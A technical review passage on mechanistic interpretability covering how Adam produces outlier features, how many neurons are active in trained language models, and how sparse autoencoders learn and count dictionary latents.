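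Adam's dependence on coordinates extends beyond the residual stream. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) studied the matrices that produce an attention head's queries and keys. The attention scores depend only on the product of these matrices, so the architecture doesn't privilege any basis inside the head. Singh trained pairs of transformers that started as the same function, but with the head's internal coordinates rotated in one of them. Under Adam, the two models separated at the first step, by about four orders of magnitude more than a pair that differed by a perturbation of 10⁻⁷. By the end of training, their query-key matrix products differed by 56% in relative terms. Under gradient descent, the rotated pair stayed as close as rounding-sized noise allowed.

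Singh also proved that any update rule applying one fixed nonlinear function to each gradient entry is affected by some rotations of the axes. Adam is unaffected only when the change of axes reorders coordinates or flips their signs. The ReLU proof allows nearly the same changes, so in an MLP layer the optimiser and the nonlinearity single out the same axes.

Training one architecture with both optimisers tests the cause of the outliers more directly. When a transformer with 12 million parameters was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD and momentum. The comparison used such a small model because SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. At least at this scale, the architecture alone doesn't produce the outliers.

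Adam doesn't seem to be the whole cause, however. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) found outliers with every normalisation layer they tried under AdamW, a standard variant of Adam. But they nearly eliminated the outliers while still using AdamW by removing the normalisation layers, with other changes to keep training stable. They averaged the size of each coordinate over tokens before computing kurtosis, so their scale starts at 1 and isn't comparable with the baseline of 3. In a model with 7 billion parameters, kurtosis exceeded 600 with the usual design and stayed below 10 with the altered one.

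Changing the optimiser to SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates computed from the gradients, also reduced the kurtosis. In a 125-million-parameter model with ordinary normalisation, it fell from 61.4 to 5.1, and the model's predictions improved. SOAP still scales each coordinate separately, so the outliers apparently depend on whether that scaling happens along the network's own axes. He and colleagues concluded that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalisation and this type of optimiser.

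An identity in their paper helps to explain the interaction. Let X be a matrix with one row per token and one column per coordinate, scaled so that its entries have a mean square of 1. Then

sum of squared entries of XXᵀ = sum of squared entries of XᵀX.

The left side measures how similar the tokens' vectors are. The right side has two parts. The diagonal entries of XᵀX give the overall size of each coordinate, and their squares add up to a constant times the kurtosis. The other entries measure how much different coordinates vary together. If the tokens' vectors become more alike, the left side grows, so either a few coordinates must become large or the coordinates must become more correlated. Rotating the axes changes how the total is split between these two parts, but not the total itself.

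He and colleagues found that the layers with the most similar token vectors tended to have the worst outliers under AdamW. The identity doesn't require this, since correlations could account for the whole increase. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression*, a 2026 paper, argues that Adam tends to concentrate the increase in single coordinates while SOAP spreads it out. It proves that the leading second-order contribution to kurtosis growth is no larger under SOAP than under optimisers that scale each coordinate separately.

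Most recent work on this question uses Muon, an optimiser without per-coordinate scaling. Muon factors the gradient of each weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and Σ contains the strength of each. It then sets all the strengths to 1 and uses UVᵀ as the update. If the gradient rotates, the update rotates with it. According to *Equal Steps, Unequal Curvature* (2026), Muon has become the reference optimiser for the hidden matrices of small and medium-sized transformers.

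In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model in several ways, each on 100 billion tokens. They wanted to remove outliers because these cause large rounding errors when a model stores its numbers in only a few bits.

| Optimiser | Other changes | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | None | 1,818.56 |
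| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | None | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for embeddings as well | None | 361.35 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | Extra learned projection next to the embeddings | 703.23 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | One shared scale in each normalisation layer | 66.69 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | Both | 0.04 |

Park and colleagues describe Muon as eliminating privileged bases, but replacing Adam with Muon only in the hidden matrices barely reduced the outliers. Adam still trained the embeddings, which also write to the residual stream, and the normalisation layers still had a separate scale for each coordinate. Elhage and colleagues kept Adam but used a single scale for all coordinates, and the outliers remained. Both results can be explained if either Adam or separate scales can sustain outliers without the other.

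In the last row of the table, Adam still trains the embeddings, but the learned projection separates their coordinates from those of the residual stream, much as the built-in rotations did in the earlier experiment. This model had no outliers, and its average benchmark score was 41.4, against 41.5 for the Adam model. A longer run on a trillion tokens also produced no outliers. Park and colleagues tested only one model size.

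Other results are less clear. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Muon with Adam for fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model. Muon gave lower activation kurtosis on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher on two and about the same on two. Fine-tuning may come too late to change existing outliers. *μnit Scaling* (2025) reports that a different way of scaling a model removed outliers from the inputs to its blocks at sizes from 1 to 13 billion parameters, but it doesn't identify how the outliers arise.

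The experiments provide good evidence that Adam's per-coordinate scaling contributes to the outliers, but weaker evidence for any complete explanation of them. The outliers give little reason to count active coordinates in the residual stream. In the model with 1,280 dimensions, at least 1,220 dimensions in a typical layer were not outliers, and nothing in these results suggests that those were near zero.

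Some structure in the residual stream doesn't depend on the axes. In 2026, Guda proposed calling the direction of the model's predicted next token privileged. This direction is the token's row in the matrix that turns residual vectors into predictions. In ten instruction-tuned models, the geometry around it differed from what variance alone would predict. The direction changes with the prediction and rotates along with the rest of the model, so while it may be important for understanding the model, it doesn't make any fixed set of coordinates special.

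### Why privilege doesn't ensure alignment

The architecture singles out the neuron axes for MLP activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes this as encouraging features to align with neurons but not guaranteeing it. The paper treats a privileged basis as a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable.

The ReLU proof shows one reason why the incentive can be weak. It covers every possible z, including those with negative entries that ReLU removes, but a trained network receives only some of these. If two neurons have positive inputs on all the data, ReLU passes both through unchanged, and the layer is linear for those two neurons. Rotating the two into each other then carries no penalty, provided their inputs stay positive. When there are more features than neurons, full alignment is impossible regardless of the incentive.

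Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, found such a gap between privilege and alignment in an image classifier. They used K-means, a clustering method, to find 256 new directions in the activation space of an early layer with 256 neurons. They scored each neuron or direction by how similar the images that activated it most were to one another. The new directions scored higher than the neurons, and this also held when they applied the method only to the half of the neurons that had scored best. Even the most interpretable neurons in this layer were therefore not the most interpretable directions available.

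## How many neurons are active in trained language models

A privileged basis is not necessarily sparse, so whether few neurons are active in a language model has to be measured. This is simple in ReLU models, where the L0 of the MLP activations is the exact number of active neurons. Most current models use smooth gates such as Swish, which almost never output zero, so researchers set the smallest activations to zero and check how much worse the model performs. This gives the number of neurons the model can do without, which may be quite different from the number that are inactive.

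### Exact zeros in ReLU models

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You et al., 2023) reports the best-known count, for T5-Base, an older language model with 24 MLP blocks of 3,072 ReLU neurons each. At initialisation, about 50% of the activations were nonzero, because random weights produce positive and negative inputs about equally often. After training, an average of 2.7% were nonzero, or about 83 neurons per block, even though the training objective did not reward sparsity. The share ranged from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12.0% in the densest.

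Li and colleagues checked whether the low average came from a few neurons that were always active while the rest were dead, meaning that they never switched on. Across 409,600 tokens, no neuron in the first block was dead. A few were active about half the time, and 93.5% were active on less than a tenth of the tokens. The other blocks looked similar, so T5-Base has both population sparsity and lifetime sparsity.

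Larger models had a lower percentage of active neurons. When Li and colleagues made the MLP blocks wider, the percentage of active neurons fell, but their number rose.

Some recent models also have activations that are exactly zero. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined two models that use squared ReLU, which squares ReLU's output and so is zero for the same inputs. In Nemotron-H-8B, 92.7% of the activations were zero, and the share hardly varied between batches of text. In the other model, which has 162 million parameters, the share rose from about 50% to 82% during training.

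In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) put ReLU into the gate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On average, 911 of the 5,632 neurons in each block were active, or about 16%. When they trained the model again with a mild L1 penalty on the activations, the average fell below 30. Mean accuracy on seven tasks was 46.2%, against 46.4% for a non-sparse model, so a model can need far fewer active neurons than it has after ordinary training.

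The number of active neurons varies widely between tokens. In the penalised model, the highest count for a token in a layer was often more than ten times the layer's mean. Fragments of web addresses and contractions such as "doesn" activated the fewest neurons, while informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most.

### Why training switches neurons off

Sparsity does not seem to depend on text and images having a simple underlying structure that the network learns to describe with a few neurons at a time. Li and colleagues tested this on an image classifier by removing the structure. They trained it with random labels, then with random pixels in place of the images. In both cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons in every layer were active after training. They also gave it an endless supply of new random images with random labels, so that it could not succeed by memorising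 them. Some middle layers then had 10% to 20% of their neurons active, still far below the 50% active before training.

Structure in the data affects how sparse activations are, but sparsity also appears without that structure. A low number of active neurons is therefore weak evidence that those neurons represent anything meaningful.

Li and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the first steps of training. Suppose that the output is a sum of columns v₁, v₂, … weighted by the activations a₁, a₂, …, and that the loss is half the squared distance between this output and a target y. For an active neuron i, the derivative of the loss with respect to aᵢ is

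aᵢ|vᵢ|² + (the sum of aⱼ vᵢ·vⱼ over the other neurons j) − vᵢ·y

At initialisation the columns are random, with mean zero and no correlation with each other or with the target. The second and third terms then average to zero and the first is positive, so reducing the activation lowers the loss on average. Intuitively, an active neuron only adds noise to the output until training has made its column useful. Once the neuron's input is negative on some token, ReLU passes no gradient back through the neuron for that token, so the token no longer contributes to updates of the neuron's weights.

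Li and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. Both proofs apply only at initialisation, because the columns depend on the targets as soon as training begins. The proofs can explain why the count starts to fall but not why it stays low. Other proposed causes of the sparsity are large step sizes in gradient descent and a bias towards solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

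### Top-p and critical sparsity

*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule called top-p for gated models whose activations have no exact zeros. The rule keeps entries in descending order of absolute value until those values add up to at least a fraction p of the vector's L1 norm, and it sets the rest to zero.

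For the vector (5, 2, 1, 1, 1) and p = 0.8, the L1 norm is 10, so the kept entries must add up to at least 8. The first two add up to 7 and the first three to 8. The rule therefore keeps three entries and deletes two, which gives a sparsity of 40%. With the same p, the sparsity is 20% for (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) and 80% for (8, 1, 1, 0, 0).

Szatkowski and colleagues avoid an arbitrary choice of p by testing many values. For each value, they apply the same p in every layer and measure the model's accuracy on nine benchmarks. They define critical sparsity as the highest sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy, so a model that originally scored 70% must still score at least 69.3%.

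They applied the rule separately to four vectors in the MLP block: the activations h, the gate values s(W_g x), the up-projection W_u x and the input x. The table gives the critical sparsity of each, in percent, for models before instruction tuning.

| Model | MLP activations | Gate | Up-projection | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.2 | 22.8 | 33.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.6 | 28.5 | 39.7 | 34.6 |
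| Gemma 3 12B | 69.5 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.1 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.4 | 26.5 | 28.8 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.6 | 25.5 | 37.1 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 46.5 | 17.2 | 29.2 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50.5 | 25.9 | 35.5 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.2 | 39.6 | 43.5 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0 | 37.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.7 | 48.0 | 52.3 | 47.4 |
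| Qwen2.5 32B | 65.7 | 40.2 | 52.5 | 54.1 |

The MLP activations tolerate the most deletion in every model. Their critical sparsity rises steadily with size in Gemma and Llama but unevenly in Qwen, perhaps because depth and width don't grow in proportion across the Qwen models. As in T5, a larger model can have a higher critical sparsity and still keep more neurons. At critical sparsity, Gemma 3 1B keeps about 3,400 of the 6,912 neurons in a layer, and the 27B model keeps about 5,600 of 21,504.

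Instruction tuning raised the figure for MLP activations to 84.1% in the largest Gemma model but lowered it in four of the six Qwen models. The figures also varied considerably between benchmarks.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) got similar results with a different measure in *Prox*. When they deleted the smallest 70% of the MLP activations, perplexity rose by less than 3% in most of the models they tested.

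Rules that delete the smallest entries have two weaknesses in gated blocks. An activation's size is partly arbitrary, so a small one can matter if its column in W_d is long. Zero may also be the wrong reference point. Song, Seo and colleagues (2026) observed in *RoShift* that a neuron's Swish values tend to cluster around a nonzero value. They subtracted each neuron's median before deleting anything, which brought more values close to zero.

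Suppose four neurons each have a median gate value of −0.2, and their values on some token are (−0.2, −0.2, −0.2, 1.5). The L0 is 4. Subtracting the medians gives (0, 0, 0, 1.7), which has an L0 of 1. Keeping the block's output unchanged then requires adding back W_d(m * W_u x), where m is the list of medians. This term is a fixed linear function of x that generally involves all the neurons, and the lower L0 does not count it.

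### Why the input can be thinned as well

The architecture does not privilege any basis for the input x, yet in the table x has higher critical sparsity than the gate values in 10 of the 13 models. If critical sparsity measured how few units represent each token, x should score low because its coordinates are arbitrary.

Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues found in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) that the inputs to the blocks of Llama-3-8B looked roughly Gaussian. An isotropic Gaussian vector isn't sparse in any orthonormal basis, but the smallest half of its entries account for only about 7% of its squared length. Setting those entries to zero therefore leaves a good approximation of the vector, even though none of them was originally zero and no gap separates them from the rest.

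The MLP activations were closer to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails. Deletion then costs less:

| Entries deleted | Squared length lost, Gaussian | Squared length lost, Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest 50% | 7% | 3% |
| Smallest 70% | 22% | 12% |

So a model can tolerate the deletion of most entries without having a sparse code. The sharper peak is not clear evidence of a sparse code either, because each activation in a gated block is a product of two numbers, and the product of two independent Gaussian numbers is more sharply peaked at zero than either factor. This multiplication may explain some of the extra tolerance of h.

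Deleting the neurons with the smallest gate values works poorly for a related reason. A small gate value can multiply a large entry of W_u x, so some of the deleted neurons have large activations.

In *La RoSA*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) rotated the inputs to each block onto their principal components, changed the weights to compensate, and deleted the smallest entries along the new axes.

Song and colleagues compared different axes for the inputs to the attention and gate projections in Llama-3.1-8B by deleting half of the input coordinates. The relative error in the outputs was 2.11% with the original axes, 1.33% with principal components and 0.70% with a rotation that also took the weights into account. The original axes are thus not especially good units, even though the model can do without many of them. Principal components help partly because the same leading directions carry most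 of the variance on many tokens, which is closer to low rank than to sparsity.

The ReLU counts don't have this problem, because ReLU outputs exact zeros. For gated models, the better evidence of sparsity is how much more of h than of x the model can tolerate losing. The difference is 23 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B but less than 5 in Qwen2.5 0.5B.

### Sparsity between and within experts

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which replace each MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of its 128 experts per token, so about 94% of the neurons in a layer are off by design. Sparsity within the chosen experts still has to be measured.

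Szatkowski and colleagues found that critical sparsity within this model's experts was at least comparable to that of ordinary models and differed widely between experts in the same layer. The 2025 paper *Mixture of Neuron Experts* also reports that most neurons in the chosen experts have very small gate values.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Execution*, tested six models with a looser criterion, the highest sparsity that keeps 95% of the average benchmark score. This sparsity was 26.5% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 89.3% for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The largest models also have shared experts, which process every token. With all the shared neurons left on, as few as 2% of the neurons in the chosen experts were enough. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B routes each token to 10 of 512 experts with 1,024 neurons each, so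 2% is about 200 of the 524,288 neurons in each layer's 512 experts.

Accuracy fell more on some tests than the average score shows. With 95% of the neurons in the chosen experts deleted, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fell only from 61.5% to 59.8% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out solutions to maths problems, it fell from 90.6% to 76.0%, and it had already lost six points at 30% sparsity. Just 5% of tokens accounted for 55% of the total change in the model's predictions, because most tokens need few neurons and a fixed cutoff removes too many from the rest. When Park, Kim and colleagues trained a small network to set the cutoff separately for each token and expert, the GSM8K score recovered to 89.8% at an average sparsity of 92.8%.

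They also examined one expert with 512 neurons. At 95% sparsity, 284 neurons never passed the cutoff on a sample of Wikipedia text, and fewer than ten were active very often. Unlike in T5-Base, much of the sparsity in this expert comes from neurons that are off on every token in the sample, and these neurons can't help distinguish one token from another.

### What the count leaves open

Even an exact count of active neurons does not show what each one represents. In the first block of T5-Base, 99% of the neurons were each active on more than 1% of the tokens, which is over 4,000 tokens in the sample. The count would be the same whether the tokens that activate a given neuron share one property or fall into several unrelated groups, as they did for Bricken and colleagues' polysemantic neurons.

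## How a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is learned and counted

Some data have a simple structure that involves more directions than there are dimensions. No basis can capture this structure, because a basis has exactly one axis per dimension.

In this example, each four-dimensional vector is a multiple of one of eight equally common directions: the standard axes, e₁ to e₄, and the four rows of the Hadamard matrix H. The table gives the L0 of the vectors in three bases and in a dictionary that contains all eight directions.

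| Directions used | L0 of standard-axis vectors | L0 of Hadamard-axis vectors | Mean L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four standard axes | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Four Hadamard axes | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| e₁ + e₂, e₁ − e₂, e₃ + e₄, e₃ − e₄ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All eight directions | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The intermediate basis in the third row has the lowest mean L0 of the three bases, so a search for low counts would select it, even though none of its axes is a direction that generated the data. No basis can reach a mean of 1 here, because at most four of the eight directions can lie along its axes.

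The eight directions form an overcomplete dictionary. Bricken and colleagues used overcomplete dictionaries because they expected the MLP layer to represent more features than it has neurons.

### From sparse coding to the autoencoder

In 1996, Olshausen and Field studied how to find such a dictionary from data, under the name sparse coding. They used natural images, and the components they found resembled the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

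In sparse coding, one looks for a matrix D, whose columns are the dictionary directions, and a code f for each vector h. Together they should minimise the total over all vectors of

|h − Df|² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Classical algorithms alternate between improving the codes for a fixed dictionary and improving the dictionary for fixed codes. They must run a separate optimisation for each new vector, which takes a lot of computation for a data set like that of Bricken and colleagues, who used 8 billion activation vectors.

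A sparse autoencoder replaces this optimisation with an encoder, which computes the code in one pass:

f = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

reconstruction = b + Df

The matrix E has one row per latent, c holds one bias per latent, and b is a constant vector. The inputs to the ReLU are called pre-activations. Gradient descent adjusts E, D, b and c together to minimise the same kind of loss.

The encoder is fast, but it can fail to produce the ideal codes even when the dictionary is perfect. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, and every data vector is a positive multiple of one of them. The ideal code for each vector has one active latent. The third latent must therefore be off on every positive multiple of (1, 0), so neither its bias nor its weight on the first coordinate can be positive. It must also be off on every positive multiple of (0, 1), so its weight on the second coordinate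 can't be positive either. But then it is also off on every positive multiple of (1, 1), where it should be on. So no ReLU encoder can produce the ideal codes for this data.

O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, call this kind of shortfall the amortisation gap. They prove that this gap can't be zero when two or more features may be active at once, under conditions in which the correct codes are recoverable in principle. In their synthetic tests, with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 active at a time, encoders with an extra hidden layer predicted the known codes better than SAE encoders did.

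Bricken and colleagues preferred the weaker encoder because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself can't access, since an MLP layer also consists of a matrix and a simple nonlinearity. This is a reasonable argument about which features to look for, but the L0 of an SAE's codes is still the number of latents its encoder uses, which can be higher than the number the dictionary needs.

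Training can also settle on a poor dictionary. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features and two latents, where only the latent with the larger pre-activation stays on. If latent 1 has the larger pre-activation for both features, latent 2 never activates and receives no gradient. Suppose the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), they are equally common, and latent 1 responds equally to both. Its best reconstruction of both features is then (½, ½), with a squared error of ½. Two working latents could reconstruct both features exactly, but no small change to the weights leads to that solution.

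Dead latents such as latent 2 are common. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no countermeasures. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match vectors that the SAE reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the remaining error. With both changes, only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest SAE were dead. The stated width of a dictionary can therefore be well above the number of directions in use.

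### Four ways to enforce sparsity

The original method uses an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the coefficients. Suppose a vector is *a* times a single dictionary direction of length 1, with *a* positive. The loss for a coefficient *f* is (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest at *f* = *a* − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a true coefficient of 0.4 becomes 0 and a true coefficient of 3 becomes 2.5. The penalty removes small coefficients, as intended, but it also makes large ones too small, which is called shrinkage.

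L1 depends on an arbitrary choice of scale here, as it does for ReLU neurons. Lengthening the dictionary directions and shrinking their coefficients to match would reduce the L1 penalty without changing L0 or the reconstruction, so Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of each direction at 1.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) used **JumpReLU**, which gives each latent a learned threshold. A pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero. The penalty is λ times L0 itself. In the example above, keeping the latent now adds λ to the loss and dropping it adds a², so keeping it gives the lower loss when a is above √λ. With λ = 1, a = 0.4 still becomes 0, but a = 3 stays 3.

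L0 provides no useful gradient on a single input, but its average over many inputs changes smoothly with each threshold, since some pre-activations always lie close to it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope of this average from the pre-activations in a narrow window around the threshold. Training then moves each threshold towards the point where dropping the latent would add an average of λ to the squared error. On Gemma 2 9B, the reconstructions were at least as good as those of TopK at equal L0.

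**TopK.** Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest pre-activations for each input, an idea that goes back to Makhzani and Frey. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone. Whether a latent stays on now depends on the other latents' pre-activations, which solves the three-direction example. With k = 1 and the dictionary directions as the encoder's rows, the vector (1, 1) has pre-activations of 1, 1 and 1.41, so only the third latent stays on. For (1, 0) they are 1, 0 and 0.71, so only the first does.

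**BatchTopK.** TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, simple or complex. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) proposes keeping the nk largest pre-activations across a batch of n inputs instead. Suppose k = 2 and a batch contains two inputs with pre-activations (9, 5, 4, 1) and (3, 2, 1, 0). TopK keeps 9 and 5 from the first input and 3 and 2 from the second. BatchTopK keeps 9, 5, 4 and 3, so the first input has three active latents and the second has one.

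*Priors in Time* (2025) treats TopK and BatchTopK as constrained optimisation and derives a separate implicit penalty for each input under TopK, but one shared penalty for the whole batch under BatchTopK.

An input's code should not depend on the other inputs in its batch, so after training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the ranking with a single threshold. They estimate this threshold by averaging the smallest pre-activation kept in each of several batches. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same procedure for all its SAEs.

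With an average of 32 active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did. The number of active latents ranged from 1 to more than 80, and the marker that opens each text accounted for the cluster at the low end. BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU throughout, but on Gemma 2 2B it preserved the model's predictions better only at the lowest L0 tested, 16.

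| Method | What the experimenter sets | L0 on one input | Mean L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | λ | Varies | Depends on λ |
| JumpReLU | λ | Varies | Depends on λ |
| TopK | k | k | k |
| BatchTopK | k | Varies | k in training, about k afterwards |

Whichever method they use, experimenters choose the mean L0, either directly or by adjusting λ until they reach the value they want. To match L0 values of 16, 32 and 64, Bussmann and colleagues set λ for JumpReLU to 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, but to 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. Barez and colleagues report that values of k between 32 and 150 are common.

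So "32 latents are active per token" describes a setting of the SAE rather than a discovery about the language model, whereas nobody chose the average of 83 active neurons per block in T5-Base. TopK with k = 32 would also produce 32 active latents on isotropic Gaussian data, which have no sparse structure. The reconstruction error at a given L0 does depend on the data, as does the distribution of active latents over inputs when the method allows it to vary. Even a low error has to be compared with a baseline, so researchers also fit SAEs to networks with random weights.

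### One vector, several codes

Unlike a basis, an overcomplete dictionary can give one vector several codes. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, the vector (1, 1) has these two, among others:

- (1, 1, 0), with an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 2
- (0, 0, √2), with an L0 of 1 and an L1 of about 1.41

If the three directions stand for features A, B and C, the first code means that A and B are present and the second means that only C is. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly. A sparsity penalty favours the second code even if the input contained A and B.

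*From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals and Images* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) reviews when the sparsest code is unique. The basic condition uses the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *Sparse and Redundant Representation Modeling of Signals* (Elad, 2019) illustrates spark with the four standard basis vectors in four dimensions plus the vector (1, 1, 0, 0). This set has rank 4 but spark 3, because the extra vector is the sum of the first two basis vectors.

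The condition follows in three steps:

1. If two different codes f and g give the same vector, then D(f − g) = 0. The nonzero entries of f − g therefore pick out a linearly dependent set of directions.
2. Such a set has at least as many members as the spark.
3. The difference f − g has at most L0(f) + L0(g) nonzero entries, so the two L0 values must add up to at least the spark.

A code with an L0 below half the spark is therefore the unique sparsest code for its vector. In the three-direction example, any two directions are linearly independent but all three together are dependent, so the spark is 3. This guarantees uniqueness for a code with one active latent, but not for a code with two. For example, the vector (2, 1) has the codes (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, √2), both with an L0 of 2, and no code with an L0 of 1.

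Computing the spark of a large dictionary is intractable in general. The mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different directions, is a cruder measure. The sparsest code is unique if its L0 is below ½(1 + 1/μ). Here the closest directions are 45 degrees apart, so μ is about 0.71 and the bound is 1.21. The guarantee again covers only codes with one active latent.

The eight directions in four dimensions are a pair of orthonormal bases, a case that Elad and Bruckstein (2002) studied in *A Generalized Uncertainty Principle and Sparse Representation in Pairs of Bases*. The cosine between any standard axis and any Hadamard axis is ½ or −½, so μ is ½ and the coherence bound is 1.5. The spark is 4. Every data vector in the example has a code with an L0 of 1, and both conditions show that this code is unique. Neither condition can guarantee uniqueness at an L0 of 2, because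 (1, 0, 1, 0) is both the sum of two standard axes and the sum of two Hadamard axes.

The coherence condition is very restrictive for real dictionaries. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))) on the coherence of d directions in m dimensions. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, the bound is 0.041, so the condition covers codes with at most 12 active latents, even if the directions are spread out perfectly. Codes with more active latents may still be unique. Stronger conditions, which random dictionaries often satisfy, guarantee recovery of k active latents when m is at least on the order of k log(d/k). A learned dictionary isn't random, so one would have to check that it satisfies them.

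All these results assume the dictionary is known. An SAE also has to learn it, and Shi and colleagues point out that accurate reconstruction alone doesn't identify the directions that generated the data.

### Rotating the data rotates the dictionary

Suppose we replace every activation vector h with Rh, where R is a rotation. We can compensate by changing the SAE in the same way, replacing D with RD, b with Rb and E with ERᵀ. The pre-activations are then

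ERᵀ(Rh − Rb) + c = E(h − b) + c

These are the same as before, and so is the code, whichever of the four methods we use. The reconstruction rotates with the data, so the error is unchanged. Every SAE for the original data therefore has an equivalent for the rotated data, with the same codes and loss. The dictionary's spark and coherence don't change either, because a rotation preserves angles and linear dependence.

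The L0 of the best dictionary's codes therefore doesn't depend on the neuron axes, but the L0 of the neurons does. If we rotated T5-Base's activations at random, nearly all 3,072 coordinates in each block would be nonzero instead of 83 on average, but the best SAE of a given width would have the same codes. We therefore can't tell from an SAE's L0 and reconstruction error whether the network's own axes are special.

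This invariance is exact for the best possible dictionary but only approximate for a trained one. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs with Adam, which treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions, so training on rotated data might produce a different dictionary. Preprocessing can also depend on the axes. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of each vector's coordinates, which removes its component along (1, 1, …, 1). If the data were rotated first, the same step would generally remove a different component of the original vector.

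The SAE's hidden layer has a privileged basis. ReLU acts on each latent separately, so the earlier proof for ReLU layers applies, and the only allowed changes of basis are reordering the latents and rescaling them by positive factors. (TopK is stricter, because rescaling one latent can change which k are the largest.) The number of active latents is therefore well defined for a given SAE, but the basis in which we count them belongs to a layer that the experimenter added, not to the language model.

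### Comparing dictionaries of different widths

Adding directions is the easiest way to lower L0. A dictionary with one direction for every data point has an L0 of 1 and no reconstruction error, but it only lists the data. Gao and colleagues make the same point about an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1, whose latents would fill the space and have no structure. Reporting the percentage of active latents makes this problem worse, because adding latents lowers the percentage even if they never activate.

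A fairer comparison measures how much information a code contains. Part of this is the information needed to name the active latents. With L0 active out of D, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible sets of that size:

| Active units | Total units | Percentage active | Bits to name the active set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 512 | 12.5% | 274 |
| 16 | 4,096 | 0.39% | 148 |
| 64 | 131,072 | 0.05% | 792 |

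The first and last rows have the same L0, but specifying which units are active takes almost three times as many bits in the wider dictionary. The last row has by far the lowest percentage and requires the most bits. Specifying the active units' coefficients takes additional bits, more for 64 units than for 16.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to judge SAEs by such a total, following the principle that the best explanation of some data is the one with the shortest description. Their simple upper bound for one code is

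L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where B is the number of bits per coefficient. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per coefficient, this is 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activation values at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The comparison favours the SAE somewhat, because it captures only 93% of the variance.

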